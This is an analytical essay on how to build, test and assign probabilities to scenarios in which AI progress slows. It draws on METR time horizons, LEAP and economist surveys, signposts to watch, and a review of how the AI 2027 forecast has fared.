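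If better algorithms only let a company run more copies of the same researcher, q is 1 and the loop can't sustain itself, so progress fades unless compute keeps growing. While compute grows, progress settles at nearly twice the rate in the compute-only model but stays proportional to compute growth, so halving that growth still halves progress.

If better algorithms also make each researcher more insightful, q could exceed 1.6, and a compute slowdown might not slow AI at all. But some steps must run in order and large groups must coordinate, which makes extra labour less useful and lowers q. The biggest gap in any attempt to put dates on a slow scenario is that nobody has measured q well, and the estimates of α and λ/β come from limited data about one company.

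### What a slow scenario should assume about AI research

To turn a slowdown into dates, a writer has to say how much AI speeds up research when the scenario starts, how that speedup changes over time, and what eventually limits it. At least three versions of these assumptions are defensible.

In one version, the recent speed-up is mostly temporary. Reinforcement learning gave developers a burst of easy gains, the true value for Anthropic is near the bottom of METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, and agents keep failing at the harder parts of the job. The dates in the worked example then apply fairly directly. New evidence could most easily undermine this version. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration.

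In another version, AI takes over most research before compute limits progress, as Davidson thinks possible, so the slowdown follows a burst. If research done by AI doubled the current pace of progress for just one year, the horizon would rise about a hundredfold, from a working week to two working years by November 2027. Growth could then slow sharply, but AI would already be far more capable than it is today. For plans that depend on what AI can do in 2030, this scenario may be closer to a fast one than to a stall.

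The third version relies on a deliberate limit. That limit must either take effect before AI can do the research on its own or cover the research as well as the training runs.

Timing is the hardest part of scenarios based on money or electricity. A market correction or a power shortage would probably not slow the growth of installed compute before 2028. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a superhuman AI researcher arrives before that slowdown. A writer who uses one of these causes should either argue that the researcher arrives later or explain why a lack of chips would still hold it back. The second argument is easier to defend as long as q is near 1.

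### Dates for other kinds of work

All these dates refer to software tasks with clear goals. METR found that time horizons in other fields follow similar exponential trends but differ greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. AI agents also did much worse when people judged the whole result than when automated tests checked it.

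The recent acceleration may cover fewer kinds of work than the long-run trend. Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed none, though it has only about a year of data from before the change. The doubling time of seven months might therefore be a better starting point for messy work than the one of 3.6 months.

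The choice of measure can shift a projected date by more than a year, as figures from inside the companies show. Naam's comparison implies that the tasks AI completed 80% of the time were about 12 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Even if OpenAI's figure doubled every 3.6 months, it would not reach a working month until October 2029. On METR's tasks, AI would reach that length at 80% success in March 2028. If compute growth halved immediately, the dates would be September 2032 for OpenAI's figure and July 2029 for METR's tasks.

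Naam's figures may exaggerate the gap. Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make 80% success very hard for any AI to reach, and Anthropic may be ahead of both companies. But a ministry should still start from figures like these if it is planning for AI that can manage a month-long project unsupervised, and from METR's if it is planning for AI that can write a month's worth of well-specified code.

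## Testing a slow scenario and giving it a probability

A scenario with dates can look finished before anyone has checked that it is coherent. Suppose a writer produces this outline in December 2026. AI companies' revenue levels off in 2027, and investors stop covering the gap between income and spending. In 2028 the growth of leading developers' compute halves. AI researchers can't make up for the missing chips, and no government pays for more. By 2029 the time horizon takes more than seven months to double.

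### Questions to ask of a finished scenario

Each step in the scenario needs a cause, and putting "because" between the steps shows where one is missing. The writer says investors stop paying because revenue has levelled off, but she hasn't explained why it levels off in 2027 after more than tripling in the first eight months of 2026. She could answer that the most eager customers have already bought all the AI they can use, and slower ones aren't ready to buy yet.

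The cause also has to be large enough and early enough. Under the simple rule that ties the horizon to compute, halving compute growth lengthens the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2, just past the threshold for "slow". Cutting compute growth by only a third would give a doubling time of 5.4 months, which is too short to count as slow. Equipment already on order keeps arriving for a year or more, so if investors pull out in late 2027, the compute slowdown should start in late 2028 or 2029.

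The causes must also be able to operate together. A chip shortage is hard to combine with the funding slump, because when investors pull out of AI, orders fall and chips become cheaper and easier to get. The two could coincide if a blockade of Taiwan caused the slump, but the scenario would then be mainly about the blockade. When two causes limit the same thing, their effects don't simply add together. If there is power for only half the planned chips, a factory problem that removes a third of them doesn't reduce the number that can run. Fast scenarios can contain contradictions too. If AI puts half the workforce out of work while household spending on AI keeps tripling, the writer has to explain where households get the money.

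Next, the writer has to explain why nobody makes up the loss. Suppose five developers could take the lead, and each has a 20% chance of escaping the slowdown. The chance that at least one escapes is about 67% if their chances are independent, but only 20% if a single shared cause determines the outcome for all five. In the outline, a slump might cripple OpenAI, but Google could fund AI from its other businesses, and the Chinese government could fund Chinese developers.

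New methods are harder to rule out, because nobody can list them in advance. The writer can at least say how large an improvement would cancel the slowdown. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times more efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If compute growth then fell to twofold, algorithms would have to become six times more efficient each year to maintain that rate. A reader can then judge whether AI researchers might manage that.

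Finally, the writer should say what she expects to see in the coming year and how that would differ in a fast scenario. In GO-Science's two slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, so no benchmark result from 2027 could count against them. Evidence for or against a late slowdown has to come from things that would change earlier, such as equipment orders, loan terms and the construction of chip factories. In the outline, revenue and borrowing weaken in 2027 while AI improves as fast as ever, so someone who watched only the benchmarks would wrongly conclude that the scenario had failed.

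### How people react

Scenario writers often describe how AI affects people but forget how people would respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes this criticism of scenarios in which AI brings disaster gradually. In one, by Kasirzadeh, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights build up until society collapses. In another, by Kulveit and colleagues, people lose their influence over the economy, culture and government as AI outperforms them. Although the harm in these scenarios is gradual, the technology keeps improving without interruption, so they are not slow-progress scenarios.

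Jedlička objects that every feedback loop in the two scenarios makes matters worse. Society slides towards catastrophe, and nobody mounts serious opposition. He lists social mechanisms that could bend such a path:

- People act on their interpretation of AI, which may differ from its actual effects.
- Campaigns form, and so do campaigns against them.
- Early choices become hard to reverse.
- Countries with different political systems adopt AI at different speeds.
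- Some people grow attached to AI systems, while others resist because they feel pushed.

People could react in these ways before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect AI to cross some threshold soon.

In one of his examples, if enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, lenders who expect AI to slow down may charge more or refuse to lend, which slows the growth of compute and, in turn, AI progress. Expectations of rapid progress also attract money, which helps bring that progress about. A slow scenario that depends on investors should therefore explain what changes their minds.

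Reactions can also counteract a slowdown. Cheaper chips attract buyers, governments that fear a rival provide funding, and public alarm fades once AI seems to have stalled. Jedlička is right that a smooth path is hard to believe when nobody in the scenario responds to it. But a list of mechanisms doesn't show how strong each one is or whether it will speed up or slow progress, and he offers his historical cases as illustrations, not as precedents that AI must follow. Each reaction added to a scenario is also one more thing that could turn out differently.

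### Why detail persuades

The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. People break this rule when the two things make a good story together. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked two groups of forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities.

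The invasion gives a reason for the break, which makes the break easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people often judge probability by how well an event fits their picture of the world, and a combination of events can fit that picture better than either event alone. A good scenario has to include causes, but those causes also make readers overestimate its probability.

In the table below, each step in both the slow story and the fast story is assigned a 70% chance of happening, given the steps before it.

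| Step | Slow story | Fast story | Chance that all steps so far have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI revenue levels off | Compute keeps growing at its recent pace | 70% |
| 2 | Investors cut their funding | AI learns to do nearly all AI research | 49% |
| 3 | The growth of leading developers' compute halves | Research speeds up despite limited chips | 34% |
| 4 | AI researchers can't make up for the missing chips | The gains carry over to messy work | 24% |
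| 5 | No government pays for more compute | No government limits AI | 17% |

Every step is more likely than not, but each complete story has only about a one-in-six chance. About two-thirds of the probability remains for other futures, including ones that nobody has written down. A department can still learn a lot from planning for either story, provided it doesn't mistake that story for the most likely future.

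Detailed scenarios can make a whole set of futures seem too likely. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasts, had experts work through detailed scenarios for several possible futures and give each one a probability. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that their totals rose above 100%, even though at most one of the futures could happen. Thinking about each future had made it seem more likely, but the experts hadn't lowered the probabilities of the others to match. The exercise distorted the judgement of open-minded experts the most, although they were usually the better forecasters.

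An official who reads a slow, a steady and a fast AI scenario in one afternoon could easily give them probabilities of 45%, 50% and 40%, which add up to 135%. Dividing each by 1.35 gives about 33%, 37% and 30%, which at least add up to 100%. It would be better for her to write down probabilities for the three outcomes before reading the scenarios, and to change them afterwards only for a reason she can name.

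### Adding up the routes

The multiplication in the table can also mislead in the other direction. It gives the chance of one exact story, and AI could slow down in several other ways. Suppose a forecaster thinks that by 2030 there is a 15% chance of a funding slump deep enough to slow AI, a 10% chance of a technical limit that does so, a 5% chance of a supply shock and a 5% chance of a binding law. These numbers are only for illustration. If the four are independent, the chance of at least one is

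1 − (0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 31%

That is twice the chance of the most likely single cause. If the causes tend to occur together, as when a blockade sets off a slump, the total is lower. It must lie between 15%, the largest of the four chances, and 35%, their sum.

The sum still leaves out slowdowns that have several small causes. For example, a mild power shortage, a modest fall in investment and slightly weaker returns from practice could together push the doubling time past seven months, though none of them would do it alone.

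Progress could also be fast for several reasons, including automated research, a new training method and a surge of government money. A long list of reasons for slow progress is weak evidence, because a sceptic could have written an equally long one in past years just before progress sped up. The forecaster should therefore check the percentage given to each reason against the historical record before adding them.

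A writer should give one probability for the outcome, such as a doubling time of seven months or more during 2029, and a separate, lower one for her story of how it happens. If she publishes only the story's probability, readers will think a slowdown is less likely than she does.

### What LEAP asked

When a writer asks people for probabilities, small differences in the question can change what the answers mean. LEAP's averages of 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress were predicted shares of a panel vote in 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute first reported them as probabilities. It wrote in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

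In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow compared this to an election. A forecast that Joe Biden would win 55% of the national vote in 2020 didn't give his chance of winning, which might have been 70%, 80% or 90%. In the same way, two experts would both answer 30% if one was almost certain that 30% of the panel would choose "slow" and the other thought it barely more likely than not.

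A small calculation shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her best prediction of the vote share is

(0.10 × 80%) + (0.90 × 10%) = 17%

Someone who read her answer as a probability would overstate her belief by more than half. The same reading would understate her belief in a likely outcome. If she gave slow progress a 90% chance and expected the same voting pattern, she would predict a 73% share. Reading predicted vote shares as probabilities therefore makes people look less sure than they are.

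A co-author of the report defended the question by saying that the institute could score the answers. In 2030 people may still disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes and reward those who predicted them well. This is a good reason to ask about votes, but the share of the panel expected to choose a scenario is not the probability that the scenario will happen. Yarrow raised the problem on 20 November 2025, and by 2 December the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement. In the new wording, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

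A forecaster can avoid much of this trouble by asking about something measurable, such as "What is the probability that METR's time horizon takes seven months or more to double during 2029?" Settling that question doesn't require a panel, but it does require a fallback in case METR stops publishing. If the outcome is too broad to measure, the forecaster can ask respondents for their own probability and ask about the panel separately.

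### What economists and others expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used LEAP's three scenarios but asked respondents for the probability that each would be the panel's most common choice. This is a real probability, although it depends partly on what respondents think of the panel. The survey also showed them LEAP's early averages of about 30% for slow, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid, which may have pulled their answers towards those figures.

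The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The table shows each group's average probability for the three scenarios and its median forecast of annual US economic growth from 2025 to 2030 under each one:

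| Group | Chance of slow | Chance of moderate | Chance of rapid | Growth if slow | Growth if moderate | Growth if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% |

The economists gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%, which Karger and colleagues present as a sign that economists expect significant advances. But on average, every group rated slow progress much more likely than rapid progress, and superforecasters also rated it more likely than moderate progress. Individual economists disagreed widely, with a quarter giving the slow scenario less than 17% and another quarter giving it more than 60%.

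Under slow progress, the median economist expects the US economy to grow by 2.0% a year, less than the 2.4% of the previous five years. The forecast for the late 2040s is also 2.0%, compared with 3.5% if AI progress is rapid. By 2030 the economy would be about 6% smaller under the slow forecast than under the rapid one. That loss would be serious for a finance ministry, but an ordinary recession and a weak recovery could cause one as large.

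Economists expect work to change less if AI progress is slow than if it is rapid. They forecast that 61.5% of American adults will be working or looking for work at the start of 2030 under slow progress, and 59.3% under rapid progress, down from 62.6% in early 2025. Even with slow progress, they expect generative AI to assist with 8% of working hours by 2030 and 25% by 2050, up from about 3% in 2024.

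Karger and colleagues then asked why economists' growth forecasts differ. About 79% of the total variance in the forecasts for 2030 came from individual economists' uncertainty about growth within a given scenario. Another 16% came from economists expecting different growth from the same scenario. Disagreement over which scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3%. Most of the remaining 5% came from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario would happen. The researchers conclude that economists disagree mainly about what AI will do to the economy, and much less about how fast it will improve. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had compared published forecasts, had reached the opposite conclusion.

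The finding has two weaknesses. Two economists may imagine different AI systems when they read "rapid", and their disagreement about AI then shows up as disagreement about economics. The economists also gave ranges only for the rapid case and overall, so the calculation merges slow and moderate progress into one scenario and misses the disagreement that matters most to someone writing a slow scenario. Merging them probably has little effect on the result, because the growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress are only 0.6 points apart. A rough calculation suggests that separating them would move one or two of the 16 percentage points.

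The conclusion therefore probably holds, at least for growth. Establishing that AI progress will be slow settles very little about the economy, so a writer should state her economic assumptions separately instead of borrowing one growth figure.

The probabilities may already have been out of date when the study appeared. In February 2026, the LEAP panel answered a shortened version of the survey. The median economist gave slow progress a 25% chance, compared with 40% in the main study, and the median superforecaster gave it 26%, compared with about 40%. Different people answered the two surveys, so opinions may not have changed. But the main study had started four months earlier, and both surveys ended before most of the evidence of faster progress in 2026. LEAP's "slow" scenario also describes a set of abilities, some of which AI may already have, so none of these figures is the probability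 of a seven-month doubling time.

### Signposts

A scenario's probability needs updating, and the fairest way to do it is to choose the evidence in advance. A signpost is an event or measurement named beforehand because it is more likely in one scenario than in another. Suppose a planner gives a 25% chance to a slowdown that begins in early 2027. She thinks METR's time horizon in November 2027 has an 80% chance of being 130 hours or less if the slowdown happens, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Her probability of a slowdown should then rise to about 84% if the horizon is that short, or fall to about 7% if it is longer.

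She would learn almost nothing from the same measurement about a slowdown that begins in 2029, because the horizon in 2027 would be about equally long with or without it. To detect that slowdown, she needs figures on revenue, spending and chips, which would weaken first. She should also write down beforehand what would count as a result if a test changes or a company stops reporting, since she may be tempted to explain away an unwelcome number after seeing it.

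The thresholds below are rough judgements based on recent rates. A time horizon of 130 hours corresponds to a doubling time of seven months, and 400 hours to one of 3.6 months. Revenue of $210 billion would mean doubling in a year, roughly the pace that OpenAI's spending commitments require. A result between the two thresholds favours neither slow nor fast progress. A year without major AI legislation or a crisis over Taiwan is only weak evidence of fast progress, because such a year is likely in most slow scenarios too.

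| Signpost | When to check | Favours slow progress | Favours fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic ($105 billion in August 2026) | August 2027 | Under $150 billion | Over $210 billion |
| METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic (about twice the earlier pace in October 2026), if METR repeats it | October 2027 | 1.5 times the earlier pace or less | 3 times or more |
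| METR's time horizon at 50% success (about 40 hours in November 2026) | November 2027 | 130 hours or less | 400 hours or more |
| AA-Briefcase tasks on which the best model meets every requirement (about 3% for Claude Fable 5) | December 2027 | Under 10% | Over 30% |
| OpenAI's data-centre capacity (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025) | December 2027 | Under 7 gigawatts | 12 gigawatts or more |
| A US law or US–China agreement that limits both frontier training and automated AI research | December 2027 | In force | None close to passing |
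| Computing power of AI chips sold in the last quarter of 2027 | February 2028 | Less than 1.5 times the figure a year earlier | At least 2.5 times |
| The largest cloud companies' spending plans for 2028 | February 2028 | No higher than in 2027 | At least 40% higher |
| Deliveries of AI chips from Taiwan | Monthly until December 2028 | Stopped for three months or more | No long interruption |

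## Why slow scenarios get less attention

Slow scenarios are scarce among detailed, dated stories about advanced AI, and none comes close to Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) in length or readership. By contrast, official sets of AI scenarios usually include a slow one, and most long-range economic planners assume without comment that AI will change little.

### Where the gap is

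Two of the OECD's four scenarios are slow, as are two of GO-Science's five, one of CFG's five and one of LEAP's three. Slow scenarios are fairly well represented in these sets, although "slow" in some of them still means AI much better than today's.

Budget and pension forecasts typically assume that growth will continue at past rates, which leaves little room for AI to transform the economy. But they aren't slow-progress scenarios, because they don't describe what AI can do. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected US growth of only 2.6% a year even under moderate AI progress, so a forecast of 2% growth is compatible with quite capable AI that few firms use well. A ministry that relies on such a forecast is assuming that AI will have small effects without deciding why.

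Slow progress is a gap in research on AI forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which the think tank RAND published in April 2026, reviews the main ways of predicting human-level AI and largely assumes that investment and improvement will continue, if at varying rates. It lists a technical plateau, a shortage of compute, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation as possible causes of another "AI winter", a long period of weak progress. It adds that lasting stagnation would greatly change the strategic picture, and that economists' work on cycles of hype and disillusionment would then be more useful than AI forecasts. By its own account, the report does not develop this alternative in detail.

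Some of the weaknesses in AI forecasting also affect fast scenarios. According to the RAND review, forecasters have few resolved predictions to learn from and draw on a narrow range of disciplines, and the most influential forecasting models have had no systematic independent testing.

Other claims that slow scenarios are neglected have less evidence behind them. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people skip the question of whether AI will transform society and go straight to whether the transformation will be good. Their example is from 2023, when prominent researchers signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Within two weeks, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited the warning as a reason to act, as if the experts all agreed. The example is good, but Fisher and Severini didn't count speeches or articles to see how typical it was.

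Kokotajlo made the opposite complaint on a Lawfare podcast. He thinks too few people are considering superintelligence, and that only a very small group does so through concrete stories. He gave no figures either. The two complaints are compatible, because slow progress can get little detailed attention given that experts consider it more likely than rapid progress, while superintelligence may also get little given how much it could matter.

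### The reach of AI 2027

Audience figures exist mainly for fast-progress scenarios. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reports that almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks and 166,000 watched one interview. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

The best-known work on the other side is *AI as Normal Technology*. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls it the most influential thing either Narayanan or Kapoor had done. The World Bank's website carries Narayanan's slides on the essay, so officials do hear the case for slow effects. But the essay is about adoption, and it doesn't lay out a timeline of events or predict that progress at the frontier will slow down.

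| Work | What it offers | Known readership | Known official audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | About 70 pages of dated story, plus research supplements | Almost a million site visitors in a few weeks | The US Vice President |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | A long essay with no dated story | No figure available | The World Bank |
| CFG's "Plateau" | A dated story of about 2,000 words, including both endings | No figure available | European policymakers, its intended readers |
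| GO-Science's "Slow Burn" | One of five shorter scenarios | No figure available | UK officials, though the health department left it out |

The table exaggerates the difference because it compares the most famous fast scenario with ordinary slow ones. CFG's fast scenarios appear on the same web page as "Plateau", and none of them became famous. One fast scenario attracted extraordinary attention, but the figures don't show that fast scenarios generally do.

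### Who writes the stories

People who expect AI to slow down or spread slowly have less reason to write a dated story about it. When the *AI 2027* team asked Narayanan and Kapoor about 2027, the two answered that it would look much like 2025. The team then asked about 2035 or 2045 and considered the lack of a concrete scenario a weakness. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that forecasting with such scenarios makes sense only within the team's worldview. They think AI's effects depend on choices that people and institutions have yet to make.

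People who avoid slow scenarios also have some evidence that stories about social effects go wrong. *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, predicted the technology with striking accuracy but got the direction of most social effects wrong, as he later conceded. A slow scenario consists mostly of social effects, so writing one means concentrating on the part he found hardest.

Even so, fast forecasters have done more than most to encourage slower scenarios. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives to *AI 2027*, and *A Medium Scenario* was one response. The team also publicised its critics, including Anton Leicht. He expects progress to slow naturally as AI becomes more important, because start-ups turn into cautious corporate suppliers, customers use up chips that research needs, and the public pushes back. The team agreed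 that these effects were real but expected an intelligence explosion to take only about a year, too short for them to matter much.

Scenario writers' beliefs therefore explain the shortage of detailed slow scenarios fairly well, but they don't explain why so few people read the ones that exist.

### Drama, and the most likely path

A slow scenario lacks the obvious climax of a fast one, in which machines overtake their makers. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) says that bold claims are the best way to get attention in technology, and gives *AI 2027* as its example. This is plausible, but one example can't show how much of the attention came from drama rather than from good writing, well-known authors and extensive research.

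Slow scenarios can also be dramatic. *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, a reader's reply to *AI 2027*, describes a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests that delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. Slow stories lack a climax caused by AI itself, though "Plateau" supplies one by having AI leap forward in its second ending.

The AI Futures Project gave a better reason for leaving such shocks out. If a crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance, someone writing the most likely story one step at a time will leave out all three, because each probably won't happen. But if they are independent, there is about a 66% chance that at least one will happen, so the most likely path can be faster than the author's median estimate. This was true of *AI 2027*. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027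 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, while their median dates were somewhat later.

The reply to *AI 2027* has the reverse problem because it includes all three shocks, and the chance of all three is only about 3%. A reader could fairly call that story far-fetched and still expect some kind of delay. This is the most convincing explanation so far, since it follows from the form of a single story and would apply even to an author with no taste for drama. But a single story would also leave out unlikely events that speed AI up, such as a surprise breakthrough, so this effect favours fast stories only when the likely surprises are mostly delays.

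### Who gains from expectations of speed

AI companies need investors to believe that large spending will pay off soon. The RAND review notes that the firms investing most are often the ones predicting the fastest progress, so their forecasts and their spending reinforce each other. An outsider who treats the spending as independent evidence for the forecasts counts the same belief twice. Firms may also spend because they fear what would happen if a rival built advanced AI first, regardless of when they expect it to arrive. Fisher and Severini similarly argue that belief in human-level AI encourages everyone to race for the advantage of being first.

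Forecasts of fast progress can reach governments. In a March 2025 submission on US AI policy, for example, Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credited the company for making a prediction but called it unlikely to come true.

The company repeated the theme when it went public. According to Cotra, its share prospectus said that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires AI to double the fastest rate of progress sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, which makes the claim less likely to be empty hype. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

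Financial interest doesn't explain *AI 2027* well, since its authors work for a non-profit and want AI companies to slow down. CFG also kept people with direct industry ties out of its expert group. Companies sometimes hide evidence of fast progress. METR reports that Anthropic redacted material because it could help other developers go faster. Commercial incentives probably help explain how often fast predictions appear in the news, but they explain much less about who writes scenarios, and they don't show that the predictions are wrong.

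### The case for preparing for fast progress first

Some planners give less attention to slow worlds on purpose. The RAND review compares AI with defence planning, in which officials prepare for an attack on Taiwan even if they consider it unlikely. It recommends concentrating on scenarios that are plausible, serious in their consequences, and lacking adequate preparation. As an argument for working on fast worlds first, this needs five premises:

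1. A fast world is likely enough to take seriously.
2. More is at stake in a fast world than in a slow one.
3. A fast world leaves so little time that people have to prepare before the evidence is conclusive.
4. Work done now would still make a difference in that short time.
5. In a slow world, people could do the necessary work later, or use what others had prepared for the fast one.

Evidence from 2026 makes the first premise hard to reject. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Even someone who thought the chance was a tenth as large would have reason to prepare.

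The second premise is weaker than it looks. Loss of control over AI, or a few people using it to seize power, would be as bad in 2045 as in 2028, and slow progress may only postpone these dangers. Fast progress is worse in large part because it leaves too little time to deal with them, and that is already part of the third premise.

In policy exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' advice varied greatly with how much time they thought they had. Officials can watch how AI develops and adjust if they have years to spare, but if human-level AI arrives in the late 2020s, they may have to make the most important decisions before the evidence is available.

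The main objection is to the fourth premise, because slow progress leaves more time for work to produce results. Training a generation of inspectors, passing a law and fixing its mistakes, or pursuing a research idea through several failures can take ten years. If superintelligence arrives in 18 months, most of that effort is wasted.

Some invented numbers show what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a planner gives a fast world a 30% chance and a slow one 70%. A project designed for the fast world would do one unit of good there. The same money spent on a project for the slow world would do four units, because the project has years to grow. The expected benefits are

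fast: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

slow: 0.7 × 4 = 2.8

The stakes in the fast world would have to be more than nine times as high to justify choosing the fast project. But if other people would later do three-quarters of the slow-world work anyway, starting it now adds only one unit. The slow project's expected benefit then falls to 0.7, and the stakes in the fast world would need to be only about 2.3 times as high to justify choosing the fast project.

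The argument therefore depends heavily on its fifth premise, that preparation for slow progress can wait. Often it can, since a government that sees AI progressing slowly can still write rules for hospital AI in 2029. Work with a long lead time is an exception. The argument also relies on money and researchers being available later, and a slump might drive them away. The RAND review suggests that preparing for the harder case often produces tools that are also useful in easier ones. That seems right for independent testing of AI systems, which is useful at any speed, but it is much less clear for a retraining scheme built around jobs that AI was expected to eliminate by 2028.

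The argument for prioritizing fast scenarios is sound for urgent work that nobody could do later, such as securing the most capable models against theft. It can help people decide where to spend an extra year of effort, but not whether to write a slow scenario at all. Few detailed slow scenarios exist, and a good one might take a few weeks to write.

It is unclear how much of the neglect this reasoning explains. The UK health department's decision to drop the slow scenarios is consistent with it, as is the RAND review's choice of subject. But the RAND review warns planners against settling on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures", which suggests that many officials still plan for slow change by default.

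### The record of slow forecasts

A simpler reason for forecasters to neglect slow scenarios is that AI progress has repeatedly outpaced them. The clearest recent example comes from LEAP's survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Panel members predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

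On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Measured in doublings, the longest measured horizon had grown in 18 days by nearly nine-tenths of what the median expert expected in more than eight months. Mythos existed before METR published the result, so part of the experts' error was underestimating what existing models could already do.

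The panel also predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. If AI could complete tasks of seven to ten hours with 80% success in November 2026, as METR's 50% figure implies, it had roughly reached that level within seven months.

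In the same survey, the median probability that human-level AI arrives before 2100 was 80%, and the median arrival date, assuming it does, was 2050. Combining the two medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding standard, most of the panel would have to agree that a single commercial system could outperform a professional in the top 10% of every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

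Someone can therefore underestimate AI's progress at programming and still have good reasons to expect human-level AI late. AI may be far from being able to run a shop, learn a job over months or recognize a bad plan. But the panel's date of 2050 is also 24 years away, and the RAND review describes a tendency, found in a limited set of past predictions, to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when the prediction is made. If that tendency shaped the panel's answer, the date reflects forecasters' habits more than AI's prospects.

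The panel's forecasts of AI's effect on society have risen slightly. On a scale that ranks technologies by that effect, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at 9, the average expert who answered both surveys predicted in the summer of 2025 that AI would reach 7.86 by 2040, and nine months later predicted 8.06. Superforecasters raised their forecast from 7.50 to 7.89.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for human-level AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus uses a definition that is easier to meet than most, but surveys of researchers and models based on compute have also shifted toward earlier dates.

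Forecasters who specialise in AI have made similar errors. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecast that underestimated progress most on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. Its author had expected the 50% horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long. However, he put the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a half or a third of METR's figure.

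### How AI 2027 has fared

Forecasts of fast progress have missed too. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate to about 75%.

*AI 2027*'s largest error on a well-known test was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation hit $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while its annualised revenue of roughly $20 billion was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The 80% time horizon kept pace with the trajectory the team had meant to publish, but grew at only two-thirds of the pace shown on the graph it released, which contained an error. Most of the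 descriptions were accurate. For example, AI agents that could book a trip appeared in 2025 and, as predicted, struggled to find regular users.

A critique in Second Thoughts noted that, by the *AI 2027* team's own estimate, AI's boost to AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. The overall grade was higher because it also included benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The second half of *AI 2027* depends on this boost to research, so in early 2026 actual progress was furthest behind the scenario on its most important prediction. A co-author of the scenario replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

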